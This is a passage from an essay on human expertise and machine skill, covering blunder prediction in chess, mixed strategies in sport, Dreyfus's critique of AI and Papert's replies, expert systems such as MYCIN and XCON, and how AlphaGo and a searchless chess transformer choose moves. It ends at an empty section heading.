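An observer may care less about which move a player will choose than about whether it will be a blunder, or serious mistake. Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, using chess endgames with no more than six pieces. Computers have solved every such position, so it is certain which moves turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. The researchers measured a position's difficulty by the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 15 of a player's 20 legal moves are blunders, the difficulty is 0.75.

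The difficulty of a position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock did. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, perhaps because a familiar-looking move was wrong, as in the Einstellung effect.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found a similar balance in complete games. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, and tested a network on equal numbers of blunders and other moves, so guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 67.7 per cent of the time given only the board, and 71.7 per cent of the time when it also had the players' ratings, the clocks and a computer's evaluation of the position. When the task was to predict whether more than a tenth of the people who faced a common position blundered in it, accuracy reached 76.9 per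 cent, probably because individual lapses average out over many people.

How predictable a player's exact move is also depends heavily on the position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's predictors all did better as the gap between the best and second-best moves widened, as the captured-queen example would suggest.

### Sports that reward being unpredictable

Chess players gain nothing by choosing at random between a good move and a bad one, but a tennis player who always served to the same corner would soon lose points. Game theory predicts that if a server mixes directions as well as possible, serves to the left and right will win equally often, since otherwise the server could win more points by using the better direction more often. The direction of each serve should also be independent of the previous ones, because the receiver could exploit any pattern.

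Mark Walker and John Wooders tested both predictions in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), using ten matches between leading male professionals. They analysed each player's serves from each side of the court separately, which gave 40 cases. The win rates for serves to the left and to the right were close enough to equal to fit the theory. The order of the serves was not quite random, because the players changed direction too often.

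A small departure from randomness gives a receiver little help. Suppose a server changes direction 55 per cent of the time instead of 50. A receiver who knows this can guess right 55 per cent of the time, but still faces 0.993 bits of uncertainty per serve, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later examined nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 professional matches. Men's win rates matched the theory very closely and women's somewhat less closely. Higher-ranked players fitted it better than lower-ranked ones, so they left less for a receiver to exploit. All the players were professionals, however, so the study compares very good players with slightly less good ones.

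Footballers face a similar problem at penalty kicks. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 kicks in professional matches and found that players scored about equally often whichever side they chose, and that their choices did not depend on earlier ones. In *Experientia Docet* (2008), he and Oscar Volij then tested whether this skill carried over to a laboratory game with the same structure. One player acted as kicker and the other as goalkeeper, and each secretly picked left or right. The table gives the kicker's chance of winning the round.

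| | Goalkeeper picks left | Goalkeeper picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker picks left | 60% | 95% |
| Kicker picks right | 90% | 70% |

If the kicker picks left with probability p, his chance of winning is 0.60p + 0.90(1 − p) against a goalkeeper who picks left, and 0.95p + 0.70(1 − p) against one who picks right. The goalkeeper can't exploit him if these two chances are equal, which happens when p is 0.20/0.55, or about 36 per cent. The kicker then wins 79 per cent of the time whatever the goalkeeper does. By the same reasoning, the goalkeeper should pick left about 45 per cent of the time.

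Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that professional footballers came close to these proportions and that their choices showed no pattern over time. University students were far from the proportions. The professionals also did better than the students in a four-choice card game that was new to both groups, which suggested that they had acquired a general ability to be unpredictable.

Two papers from 2010 cast doubt on this. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley ran the games with students, professional bridge players, world-class poker players and American professional footballers, and none of the four groups played close to the theory. Wooders reanalysed Palacios-Huerta and Volij's own data and found that professionals who had picked an option too often in the first half of the session tended to pick it too rarely in the second, so their overall totals were closer to the theory than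 their play in each half. An opponent keeping count could have exploited this. On this and two related tests, the students played closer to the theory than the professionals did.

The evidence from real matches is the stronger of the two, because there is a lot of it and the players had every reason to try. In those matches, top professionals are hard to predict from their earlier choices, and the best are probably the hardest. This is the opposite of the result for chess, because good servers and penalty takers mix their choices on purpose. It is doubtful that experts carry this skill over to unfamiliar games.

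### Looking round a cockpit

Student pilots learn to scan their instruments in a set order, so an observer who knows the order can predict where a student who follows it will look next. In 1976 Jack De Maio and colleagues compared student and instructor pilots for the US Air Force. The instructors found errors in instrument displays faster and more accurately than the students, but the researchers detected no pattern in the instructors' scanning. Hubert Dreyfus liked to tell a story of Air Force psychologists who found the same thing, to the surprise of instructors who thought they still used the scan they taught.

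This is the clearest measured case of the Dreyfus brothers' claim that novices are predictable because they follow rules and experts are not. But failing to detect a pattern does not show that there was none. An expert might look first at whichever instrument matters most in the current phase of flight, and a search for a fixed sequence would miss this. Testing for such patterns would require training a predictor on a large number of instructors' eye movements along with the state of the aircraft, much as Maia was trained on chess players' moves. The instructors might well turn out to be easier to predict than the students.

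### Formulas that predict judges

Clinicians often say that they respond to the whole pattern of a case, so clinical diagnosis seems a good place to look for experts whose judgements can't be captured by rules. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), using judgements that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, some of them trainees. Each had used personality-test scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic.

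For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. Such a formula is a strict rule that ignores how the scores combine into patterns, but the formulas reproduced the ratings well. Most of them also predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on. On average, a psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the corresponding formula had a correlation of 0.31.

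The formulas did better because they were consistent. If a psychologist's ratings were the formula plus random noise, their correlation with the truth would equal the formula's correlation with the truth multiplied by the correlation between the ratings and the formula. In studies of this kind that last correlation is often around 0.8, which would give 0.8 × 0.31, or about 0.25. The psychologists' actual correlation was 0.28, so their departures from their own formulas may have contained a little real information, but not enough to make up for the noise. Any broken-leg exceptions they recognised correctly would be part of that information, so there can't have been many.

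The formula's success is weaker evidence about how the psychologists thought. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that even formulas with randomly chosen weights did about as well at diagnosis, with an average correlation of 0.30, as long as each score counted in the right direction. Almost any sensible weighted sum gives similar answers when the scores are correlated, so a good match does not mean a psychologist was adding up scores.

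Goldberg's study shows that an outsider with a simple formula can predict the judgments of trained professionals in a task that many of them regard as a matter of trained intuition. It was not designed to compare novices with experts, so it cannot show which are easier to predict. The Dreyfus brothers could fairly object that a sheet of test scores leaves out most of what a clinician responds to in a patient. But professionals are not always harder to predict in richer settings. The judges Konečni and Ebbesen studied, for example, relied heavily on other people's recommendations in court.

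## The argument that rule-following machines cannot be experts

A formula can reproduce a clinician's judgements even if the clinician never adds up any scores. Hubert Dreyfus argued that this cannot work for skilled behaviour in general. He set out his case in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation and developed it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In *Mind Over Machine* (1986), he and his brother combined it with their stages of skill. The argument runs roughly as follows:

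1. A digital computer works on separate, unambiguous pieces of data and follows explicit rules.
2. In most real situations, any of an unlimited number of facts might matter, and what each fact means depends on the others.
3. Rules for picking out the facts that matter would need further rules for applying them, without end.
4. People escape this because their bodies, needs and experience let them see what matters without applying a rule.
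5. A computer therefore cannot match human experts, except at tasks that are cut off from the rest of life.

### Four assumptions behind early AI

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) begins with Herbert Simon's 1957 predictions that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. By 1965 the best-known chess program, by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Simon, had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years without getting good translations. Dreyfus saw quick early success followed by unexpected difficulties in each area, and suspected that researchers had solved the easy part and were near a limit.

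In *What Computers Can't Do*, he explained their continued optimism by four assumptions.

| Assumption | Content | Dreyfus's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The brain works in discrete steps, as if its neurons were on/off switches | Nerve cells also combine signals in graded amounts |
| Psychological | The mind works on bits of information according to formal rules | The steps in Newell and Simon's programs never fully matched what people reported while solving the same problems |
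| Epistemological | Rules can express all orderly behaviour, and a computer can use them to reproduce it | People understand sentences that break the rules |
| Ontological | The world consists of facts that are independent of one another | Which facts matter, and what they mean, depends on the situation |

Researchers who wanted machines to match human results by any method could give up the psychological assumption but not the epistemological one. Dreyfus's counterexample was the sentence "The idea is in the pen". People discussing promising authors would understand it at once. A program with rules about which objects fit into fountain pens, playpens and pig pens would have to reject the sentence or guess. Dreyfus thought that such a program must either fail until someone revises its rules, or start with every rule it will need, including rules for how to break the rules.

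A programmer could easily add a rule for this sentence. Dreyfus's objection matters only if exceptions keep arising faster than people can write rules for them, and nobody can tell whether they do from one example.

### Relevance and the regress of rules

Dreyfus used betting on a horse race to show how hard it is to tell which facts are relevant. He allowed that a program might beat the average bettor by using the horse's age, past performance and jockey. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, yet if it ignored them it would sometimes miss the decisive fact. Picking extra facts at random would not help, since someone would first have to list them. Dreyfus thought that people keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness until one becomes important.

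In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968), a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, replied that people also miss decisive facts. He accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human" fallacy, which is crediting people with an unlimited grasp of facts and then faulting machines for lacking it. This is a good reply to the claim that machines must do worse, because Dreyfus had shown only that a program would lose some races that an intelligent person could win. As with Meehl's broken leg, we also need to know how often each is right. But Papert's reply does not explain how people pick out relevant facts as well as they do.

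Dreyfus argued that adding rules for deciding what is relevant leads to a regress. Newell, Shaw and Simon had found that their problem-solving programs needed a planning stage to separate essential steps from inessential ones. If the planning program has to draw that distinction, it needs another program to plan its planning, and so on. The British sociologist Harry Collins, following Wittgenstein, calls this the "rules regress". In *The New Orthodoxy*, Collins (2008) describes a computer with one rule for dinner parties (bring a bottle of wine) and another for restaurants (buy one). It also needs a rule for telling which situation it is in, and then a rule for applying that rule.

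The regress does not show that rule-following machines cannot act, because a computer's circuits carry out each instruction without consulting another about how to do it. Dreyfus also accepted that a programmer can stop the regress by deciding in advance what is essential. The problem remains for situations the programmer did not foresee, which are rare in chess and common in conversation.

Dreyfus also described a circularity in defining danger in chess. To judge whether a piece is in danger, a program has to consider whether capturing it would allow a forced mate, who is attacking, and much else, but the definitions of some of these terms refer back to danger. A human player defines danger only as precisely as the decision requires, and Dreyfus thought a computer could not do this.

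Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation alone gives the value of x or y, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. For example, the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the definition works because it stops at 0, whose factorial is 1. Papert thought Dreyfus often concluded that no procedure exists because he could not think of one, an error Papert called the "unthinkable" fallacy.

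Papert was right that circular dependence is no obstacle in itself. But language is harder than algebra because nobody has equations for it, and Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem. His best example of a program using context was Daniel Bobrow's, which solved algebra problems written in English. It could interpret its sentences because Bobrow had programmed it to treat every story as describing an algebraic relationship.

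### Initiative, involvement and risk

Dreyfus thought that an expert needs to work out what matters without being told, and that computers cannot do this because nothing matters to them. He argued in 1965 that relevance depends on goals, that goals depend on needs, and that people often do not know what they need. They feel uneasy and discover what was wrong only when some action relieves the feeling. A programmer cannot enter such a need as data, because nobody can state it beforehand.

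In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that risk teaches people what matters. They imagine a competent driver who overtakes dangerously and avoids a crash only because another driver reacts quickly. He might respond by adopting a stricter rule, such as never to rush, which they think would keep him timid and merely competent. Or he might feel the fright without analysing what went wrong. He would then be less likely to overtake in similar situations, and with enough such experiences, preferably good ones, he could become a relaxed expert.

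In this account, emotion reinforces successful responses and supplies goals. A machine can use a simple score for reinforcement. Arthur Samuel's draughts (checkers) program, which he developed at IBM in the 1950s, improved with practice by adjusting how it evaluated positions. The Dreyfus brothers have a stronger case about goals, because Samuel's program could not decide to lose a game to encourage a child.

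Many experts, though, work towards goals that other people have set. A chess player doesn't have to discover that winning matters, and the law sets out what a bail judge should consider. The brothers also offered little evidence that learners need to feel risk. Their example of a driver is imaginary, and Benner's observations of nurses cannot show whether detachment stopped nurses from improving or struggling nurses became detached.

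### Rules at a lower level

The weakest step in Dreyfus's argument is the inference from "experts do not consult rules" to "no rule-governed process can produce expertise". The brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, so in principle a computer could solve the equations that describe it and produce the same behaviour. Dreyfus accepted this in 1965, but replied that the computer would be processing information about chemistry. That is a fair point against researchers who hoped to find rules for chess or translation, but a computer simulating a chess expert's brain would still play expert chess by following rules.

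Dreyfus also thought that simulating a brain was impossible in practice. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he cited Hans Bremermann's estimate that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. By that estimate, a computer as heavy as the Earth could process only about 4 × 10⁹¹ bits in a billion years. This limit is a barrier to searching every possible chess game, but it is weak evidence against simulating brains, which are under the same limit. A brain weighs about 1,400 grams, so that computer's limit is about 4 × 10²⁴ times higher than the brain's.

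Dreyfus mentioned a simpler possibility in the same book, a program that simulates a large network of randomly connected neurons. He noted that it would be "in no sense a heuristic program", meaning it would contain no rules of thumb for the task, so he did not count it as AI in Simon's or Minsky's sense. His conclusion is therefore much narrower than his title suggests. It covers programs whose rules are about the things an expert deals with, such as patients or chess pieces, but not every program a computer can run.

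In 1979 the Dreyfus brothers described another machine without task rules. A hologram records the pattern of light from a scene. If someone lights it with the light reflected from a particular object, such as a fingerprint, bright spots appear wherever the scene contained that object. They pointed out that this device recognises similarity without analysing features, and suggested that the brain might do something comparable. But the laws of optics explain how the hologram works, so a computer could use them to calculate where the bright spots would appear, without any rules about fingerprints.

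Papert made a similar point about computers. A young woman who knew no programming once asked him how a robot at MIT recognised building blocks. A block usually shows nine edges, but the program might accept one that showed six, or look again if it found only four. She wanted to know exactly when it would do each, but any answer short enough for her to follow was incomplete. The program's instructions were steps such as moving a number from one place in memory to another, and none mentioned edges or blocks.

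Papert imagined people watching a sealed computer sort cubes into two piles. They would soon find approximate rules for its choices but might never find the exact ones, and could wrongly conclude that no program could sort the cubes that way. Every step in the machine follows a rule, yet there may be no usable rule stated in terms of cubes and edges. Similarly, even if an expert cannot state any rules, a computer may still be able to reproduce the workings of the expert's brain.

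### Getting rules out of specialists

Dreyfus's argument is stronger against programs made of rules about the task, because they have only calculative rationality, the beginner's way of applying rules to separate facts.

Many AI researchers thought that their programs did not know enough yet. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, estimated that great intelligence would take about a million facts. He predicted in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of AI within a generation. Around 1970, programs meant to understand children's stories ran into trouble because they lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as logical statements. His staff eventually entered millions of them, and Cyc found some commercial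 uses, but it never acquired the general common sense Lenat was aiming for.

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University tried to avoid the problem by using expert systems, which deal with specialised fields where everyday knowledge matters less. He believed that experts had turned their rules into habits, as people do when they learn to tie their shoelaces, and that an interviewer could recover the rules. But when he suggested a rule to experts, they tended to agree and then add that anyone who saw enough cases would find it wasn't true after all. At that point, he wrote, knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

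Dreyfus and Dreyfus compared Feigenbaum to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro for a rule for recognising piety and got only examples. They argued that an interviewer who presses experts for rules gets the ones they learned in school, so an expert system built from those rules can beat beginners but is "at best competent". Their argument goes too far, because the neonatal nurses who detected infections were eventually able, with help, to name cues that were not in any textbook.

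In their 1979 report, Dreyfus and Dreyfus had already accepted that programs could do as well as experts where the data were abstract to begin with, as in the algebra program MATHLAB and in DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. They also accepted that programs could match experts who had to work from the same limited data, as in medical diagnosis from blood tests, and could succeed in games with fixed rules. They discounted a successful simulation of a bank officer choosing investments on the grounds that the law restricted his options and the accounts were small. Each exception is reasonable, but much professional work is restricted in one of these ways.

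They had in mind MYCIN, a medical program that a team at Stanford built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them who had recommended each one. The specialists rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. This counts against the description "at best competent", although MYCIN beat the best doctor by only two of the 80 ratings. The doctors worked from written summaries, so they could not use what they might have noticed at the bedside.

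MYCIN could give dangerous advice outside its field. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that, for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestine, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of diarrhoea first. MYCIN's rules did not include the fact that losing fluid can kill, and the program had no way to detect the omission. Researchers call this weakness brittleness, and it is close to what Dreyfus meant by the problem of relevance.

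XCON was one of the most successful commercial expert systems. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which used it from 1980 to check customers' computer orders and work out how the parts fitted together. Digital estimated that it saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. XCON grew from roughly 750 rules to about 6,200 by 1987, and Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of them changed every year, partly because Digital kept introducing new products. XCON therefore supports both sides of the argument, because written rules were good enough for valuable skilled work in a well-defined field, but people had to keep rewriting them.

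Collins argues in *Artificial Experts* that machines can also seem to mimic us because we help them out or overlook their mistakes. A doctor who read MYCIN's advice on cholera would add the missing fluids without thinking of it as a correction. The system would then look more expert than it was, which would be dangerous only if the user were not a doctor.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus add that almost all the expert-system companies went out of business. This is weaker evidence for their argument, because some of them sold specialised computers that cheaper general-purpose machines soon overtook.

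### Beating the world champion by calculation

In 1965 Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He thought that computers could handle rote association and simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses, logic and draughts, but not everyday activities, such as using language. In his view, they could handle complex formal tasks, such as chess, only to a small extent, because a good player needs an intuitive sense of the whole board as well as calculation.

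Papert saw no principled reason to put draughts and chess in different areas. A player has about 7 legal moves in an average draughts position and about 30 in chess, so looking six moves ahead means examining about 118,000 sequences in draughts and 729 million in chess. A computer 6,000 times as fast would make up the difference. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s and early 1960s.

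By 1979 chess programs played at expert level, the class just below master. The Dreyfus brothers thought this was a poor result for machines that examined three million sequences of moves while a grandmaster considered about 200. They still listed chess among their exceptions, because its fixed rules let a program replace human perception with "brute force calculation".

IBM's Deep Blue took that approach much further. It examined up to 200 million positions a second and scored them using thousands of features that its engineers had chosen with help from grandmasters. Garry Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, but Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Six games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, but better programs were soon clearly stronger than the best humans. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 on an ordinary computer.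 The chess program Stockfish judged positions by a hand-written formula until 2020.

Simon's prediction came true thirty years late, by a method very different from how grandmasters think. Deep Blue's win refutes the view of chess that Dreyfus held in 1965. It is consistent with the brothers' position in 1979, but only because they had by then stopped claiming that a machine needs human perception to play chess well. The match has no bearing on Stuart Dreyfus's separate claim that an expert must care about the outcome.

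### The quarrel with AI researchers

Paul Armer of RAND, who had hired Dreyfus, expected an impartial assessment but received an attack on the whole field. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* says that Armer delayed publication, then decided that disliking the paper's conclusion was no reason to suppress it. The paper sold very well.

Dreyfus's comparison of AI to alchemy, and his suggestion that Simon had hidden his difficulties, angered researchers. Papert showed that some of the accusations were unfair. Dreyfus had criticised Simon for a 1962 article that didn't mention his chess program's failures, but the article described people following a set of rules by hand, and a frank account of the program's mediocre play appeared four months later. Dreyfus also quoted Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as saying that chess machines could match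 a master's moves into the middle game. He left out Wiener's next sentence, which said that when they go wrong "they will go very wrong". Papert was just as rude, remarking that his maiden aunt Agatha held the same opinions as Dreyfus and expressed them equally well.

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game above a phrase from his 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that the phrase was a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction. He was right about that sentence, but he had also written that significant progress in such areas would need a different kind of computer. One amateur's loss to a program is little evidence about the nature of skill, but it was much better evidence that Dreyfus had put the limit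 in the wrong place.

Some computer scientists were sympathetic to Dreyfus. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had built one of the first automatic dictionaries, wrote a friendly preface to Dreyfus's 1972 book, urging AI researchers to learn from Dreyfus and correct his mistakes gently. Terry Winograd had written SHRDLU, a celebrated program that moved simulated blocks in response to English commands. Dreyfus's criticisms later helped persuade Winograd that such programs would not lead to real understanding, and Winograd taught Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. In 2008 Collins wrote that Dreyfus had joined the mainstream after an unjustified delay of decades. According to an encyclopedia article on Dreyfus's views, most introductions to the philosophy of AI now discuss his objections, as does the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

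Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined Dreyfus's 1965 paper as a forecast. They found it remarkably accurate for an outsider, and for the right reasons, especially about the difficulty of ambiguous language. They compared it with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. The organisers were among the most qualified people in the world, and they thought ten researchers could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. In 1965 it would have been reasonable to trust such experts over a philosopher, but Dreyfus's forecast proved more accurate.

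Armstrong and colleagues fault Dreyfus for overconfidence. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and did not foresee that researchers would find new methods. Digital computers later beat the best human players at chess, produced usable translations and won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which is full of wordplay. They also reject his later claim that he had never called AI's goals impossible, because his 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit. The charge of overconfidence fits his forecasts about language better than those about chess, where the reason he gave for the difficulty turned out to be wrong.

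They also quote the historian Daniel Crevier, who thought that researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's points much earlier if he had been less aggressive. This is plausible, though much of Papert's reply was about technical errors that a politer paper would still have contained.

### Collins and the missing society

Collins agrees with Dreyfus that written rules cannot capture everything experts know, but disagrees about what the rules leave out. Dreyfus emphasised the body and the individual's experience. In *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, Collins (2011) objects to treating expertise as a property of individuals who pass through stages. He thinks the crucial part belongs to communities, and that a person acquires it by living and talking with their members.

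Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish two kinds of action. People can perform a mimeomorphic action by making the same movements every time, as when they dial a telephone number. A polimorphic action requires movements that vary with the social setting. For example, someone who greeted everybody in the same way would soon stop seeming to greet them. Collins says that if he called his beloved a bastard after a long separation, she might hear it as love, but the same words would go badly with almost anyone else. A machine that doesn't understand the society can copy mimeomorphic actions but not polimorphic ones.

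Collins applies the distinction to the cyclist, Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge. Balancing is mimeomorphic, and engineers have built machines that do it. People cannot balance by following a formula, but only because their brains are too slow. On an asteroid with very weak gravity, a bicycle would fall so slowly that a rider could follow written instructions. He calls this somatic-limit tacit knowledge, because only the limits of the human body make it tacit. Riding in traffic, by contrast, requires knowing how other road users behave and what they expect, which differs between China and America. He calls this collective tacit knowledge.

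Collins and his co-workers tested whether people can acquire a community's knowledge through language alone by questioning colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. In a test based on conversation, judges could not tell them from people with normal colour vision. A sociologist who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists also passed as one when physicists compared his answers with a real physicist's. The results support Collins's view that a person can learn to talk like an expert without doing what the expert does, though Dreyfus and others disputed this interpretation. The results do not show that the sociologist could have built a detector, and Collins does not claim this.

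Collins's distinction explains the record of expert systems rather well. XCON succeeded at fitting parts together, which has little to do with social life, while programs for conversation and translation did badly. But in 2008 he wrote that no foreseeable machine could ride a bicycle in traffic as people do in a particular society. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through traffic in American and Chinese cities. Their developers trained them partly on large records of how people there drive, so the cars may have acquired some of a society's habits without belonging to it.

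## Machines that learn skill from examples

Driverless taxis learned partly from records of people driving, and the Dreyfus brothers saw early that a neural network might acquire a skill this way. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* presents neural networks and symbolic AI as two opposed visions of what computers could do. But the brothers doubted that a network would generalize to new cases as a person would.

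### What the Dreyfuses expected of neural networks

*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) compares four accounts of what experience does to a professional such as a surgeon. On the view behind expert systems, surgeons unconsciously apply a theory of their field. On Herbert Simon's later view, they store tens of thousands of cases and look up similar ones. On a purely associative view, trial and error changes the brain directly, and nobody could describe the changes in surgical terms. The brothers agreed with this last view, except that they thought experience works on a brain already shaped by the beginner's rules, which leave an imprint even when the expert no longer uses them.

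They wanted the imprint to explain why experts agree. Surgeons see different patients in different orders, yet they usually respond similarly to a new one. But two networks can give the same answers to every training example and completely different answers to the next case, because many settings of their connections fit the examples equally well. Kripke's puzzle about quaddition arises for the same reason, since a finite set of sums fits more than one operation.

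The Dreyfus brothers used a story they called a legend to illustrate how a network can learn the wrong thing. In it, the army trained a network to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of woods without them. The network did well on pictures the researchers had held back, then failed completely on new ones. The tank pictures came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The writer Gwern Branwen later searched for the original experiment and found no record of it, but researchers have documented similar failures in real networks.

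The network had arguably generalised well, but to a type its trainers did not have in mind. The brothers concluded that a network would group things into types as we do only if it resembled a human brain in its size, structure and socialisation. They proposed building a beginner's concepts into a network before training it on cases, though they admitted that nobody knew how. They saw no theoretical reason why networks could not master an isolated field such as chess, where bodily needs and social habits matter little.

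### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A network that plays a board game receives the position as a list of numbers, such as a 1 for each square with a white knight on it and a 0 for every other square. It multiplies these numbers by its connection strengths, adds up the products, repeats similar steps through many layers, and finally gives each possible move a probability. The strengths start out random, so at first the probabilities are useless. The training procedure then takes a position from a strong player's game and changes every strength slightly in the direction that makes the player's move more probable. If the network had given that move 2 per cent, a surprise of 5.6 bits, the change might raise the probability to 2.1 per cent. After millions of positions, the network gives good moves high probabilities even in positions that were not in its training data, although the training included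 no explanation of why those moves are good.

AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play Go, combined networks like this with search. David Silver and colleagues described an early version in *Nature* in January 2016. They trained a policy network, which proposes moves, on 30 million positions from games between strong players until it matched 57 per cent of the players' moves. They improved a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and used its games to train a value network, which estimates who is winning. Without search, the improved policy network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, one of the strongest freely available Go programs.

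When AlphaGo searched, it played out thousands of imagined continuations. At each step it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the continuations that began with the move, where 0 means an even game. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of continuations tried from the position, n is the number that began with this move, and c is a constant. The policy network's probabilities therefore determine which moves the search tries first, and the results count for more as the search goes on. Suppose that c is 5, N is 10,000 and all the results so far have been even. A move with a probability of 50 per cent that has already had 5,000 tries scores 0.05. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and no tries also scores 0.05, so only at about this point would the search try it. If the more probable move had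 produced bad results, the search would have tried the unlikely one sooner.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised professional commentators, and some thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits of surprise. Like Maia's predictions in chess, this estimate was about what people would play, so it did not mean that AlphaGo rated the move as poor.

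Move 37, often cited as a sign of machine intuition, came from search and from the value network's evaluation of where the move led. The part of AlphaGo that learned from human players would almost never have suggested it. In the Dreyfuses' terms, choosing a move this way is closer to testing an intuition than to acting on one. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about 1 in 10,000. That low rating, a forecast of human play, had steered AlphaGo's search away from the move, and AlphaGo played badly for several moves afterwards.

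In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go and learned entirely by playing itself. It beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. The brothers had proposed building in a beginner's concepts first. AlphaGo Zero played Go well without them, though its style was less like a human's as a result.

### Grandmaster chess without search

AlphaGo's search makes it hard to tell how much its networks could do alone. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) describe a chess program that does not search in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict those estimates.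 To choose a move, the program rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one.

The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization cannot explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The same network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that the ratings of the two groups of players may not be comparable.

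They also ran a tournament among programs, which allows a direct comparison of the same system with and without search.

| System | Policy network only | Value network only | Networks with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero for several games, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same method. The policy network corresponds to the move that comes to a master's mind, the value network to the master's sense of who stands better, and search to calculation. Adding search raised Leela's rating by 440 points over the value network alone, which by the Elo formula gives an expected score of about 93 per cent against that network. This matches the research on human players, in which recognition supplies good moves and calculation improves on them. The strongest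 programs continue to use both. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3652 and Leela's as 3444.

Ruoss and colleagues' transformer learned its quick judgements from Stockfish's calculations. Stockfish's evaluation was itself a network that had learned from an older Stockfish, which used a formula people wrote by hand. The transformer's judgement therefore derives partly from handwritten chess rules, although it contains none. The Dreyfuses thought early rules leave roughly this imprint on an expert, but AlphaZero's strength shows that a machine can play well without it.

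The transformer also has a weakness that fits the Dreyfuses' account of what experts have and machines lack. When several moves all win, it rates them equally and has no memory of which plan it was following. In one game a smaller version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three, and nothing guaranteed that it would continue with that plan on the next move. Some winning positions ended in draws or losses. Ruoss and colleagues solved the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move in such positions. A human master keeps a plan from move to move and wants to finish the game, though a program that uses search can finish it without that desire.

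### Calculation inside the intuition

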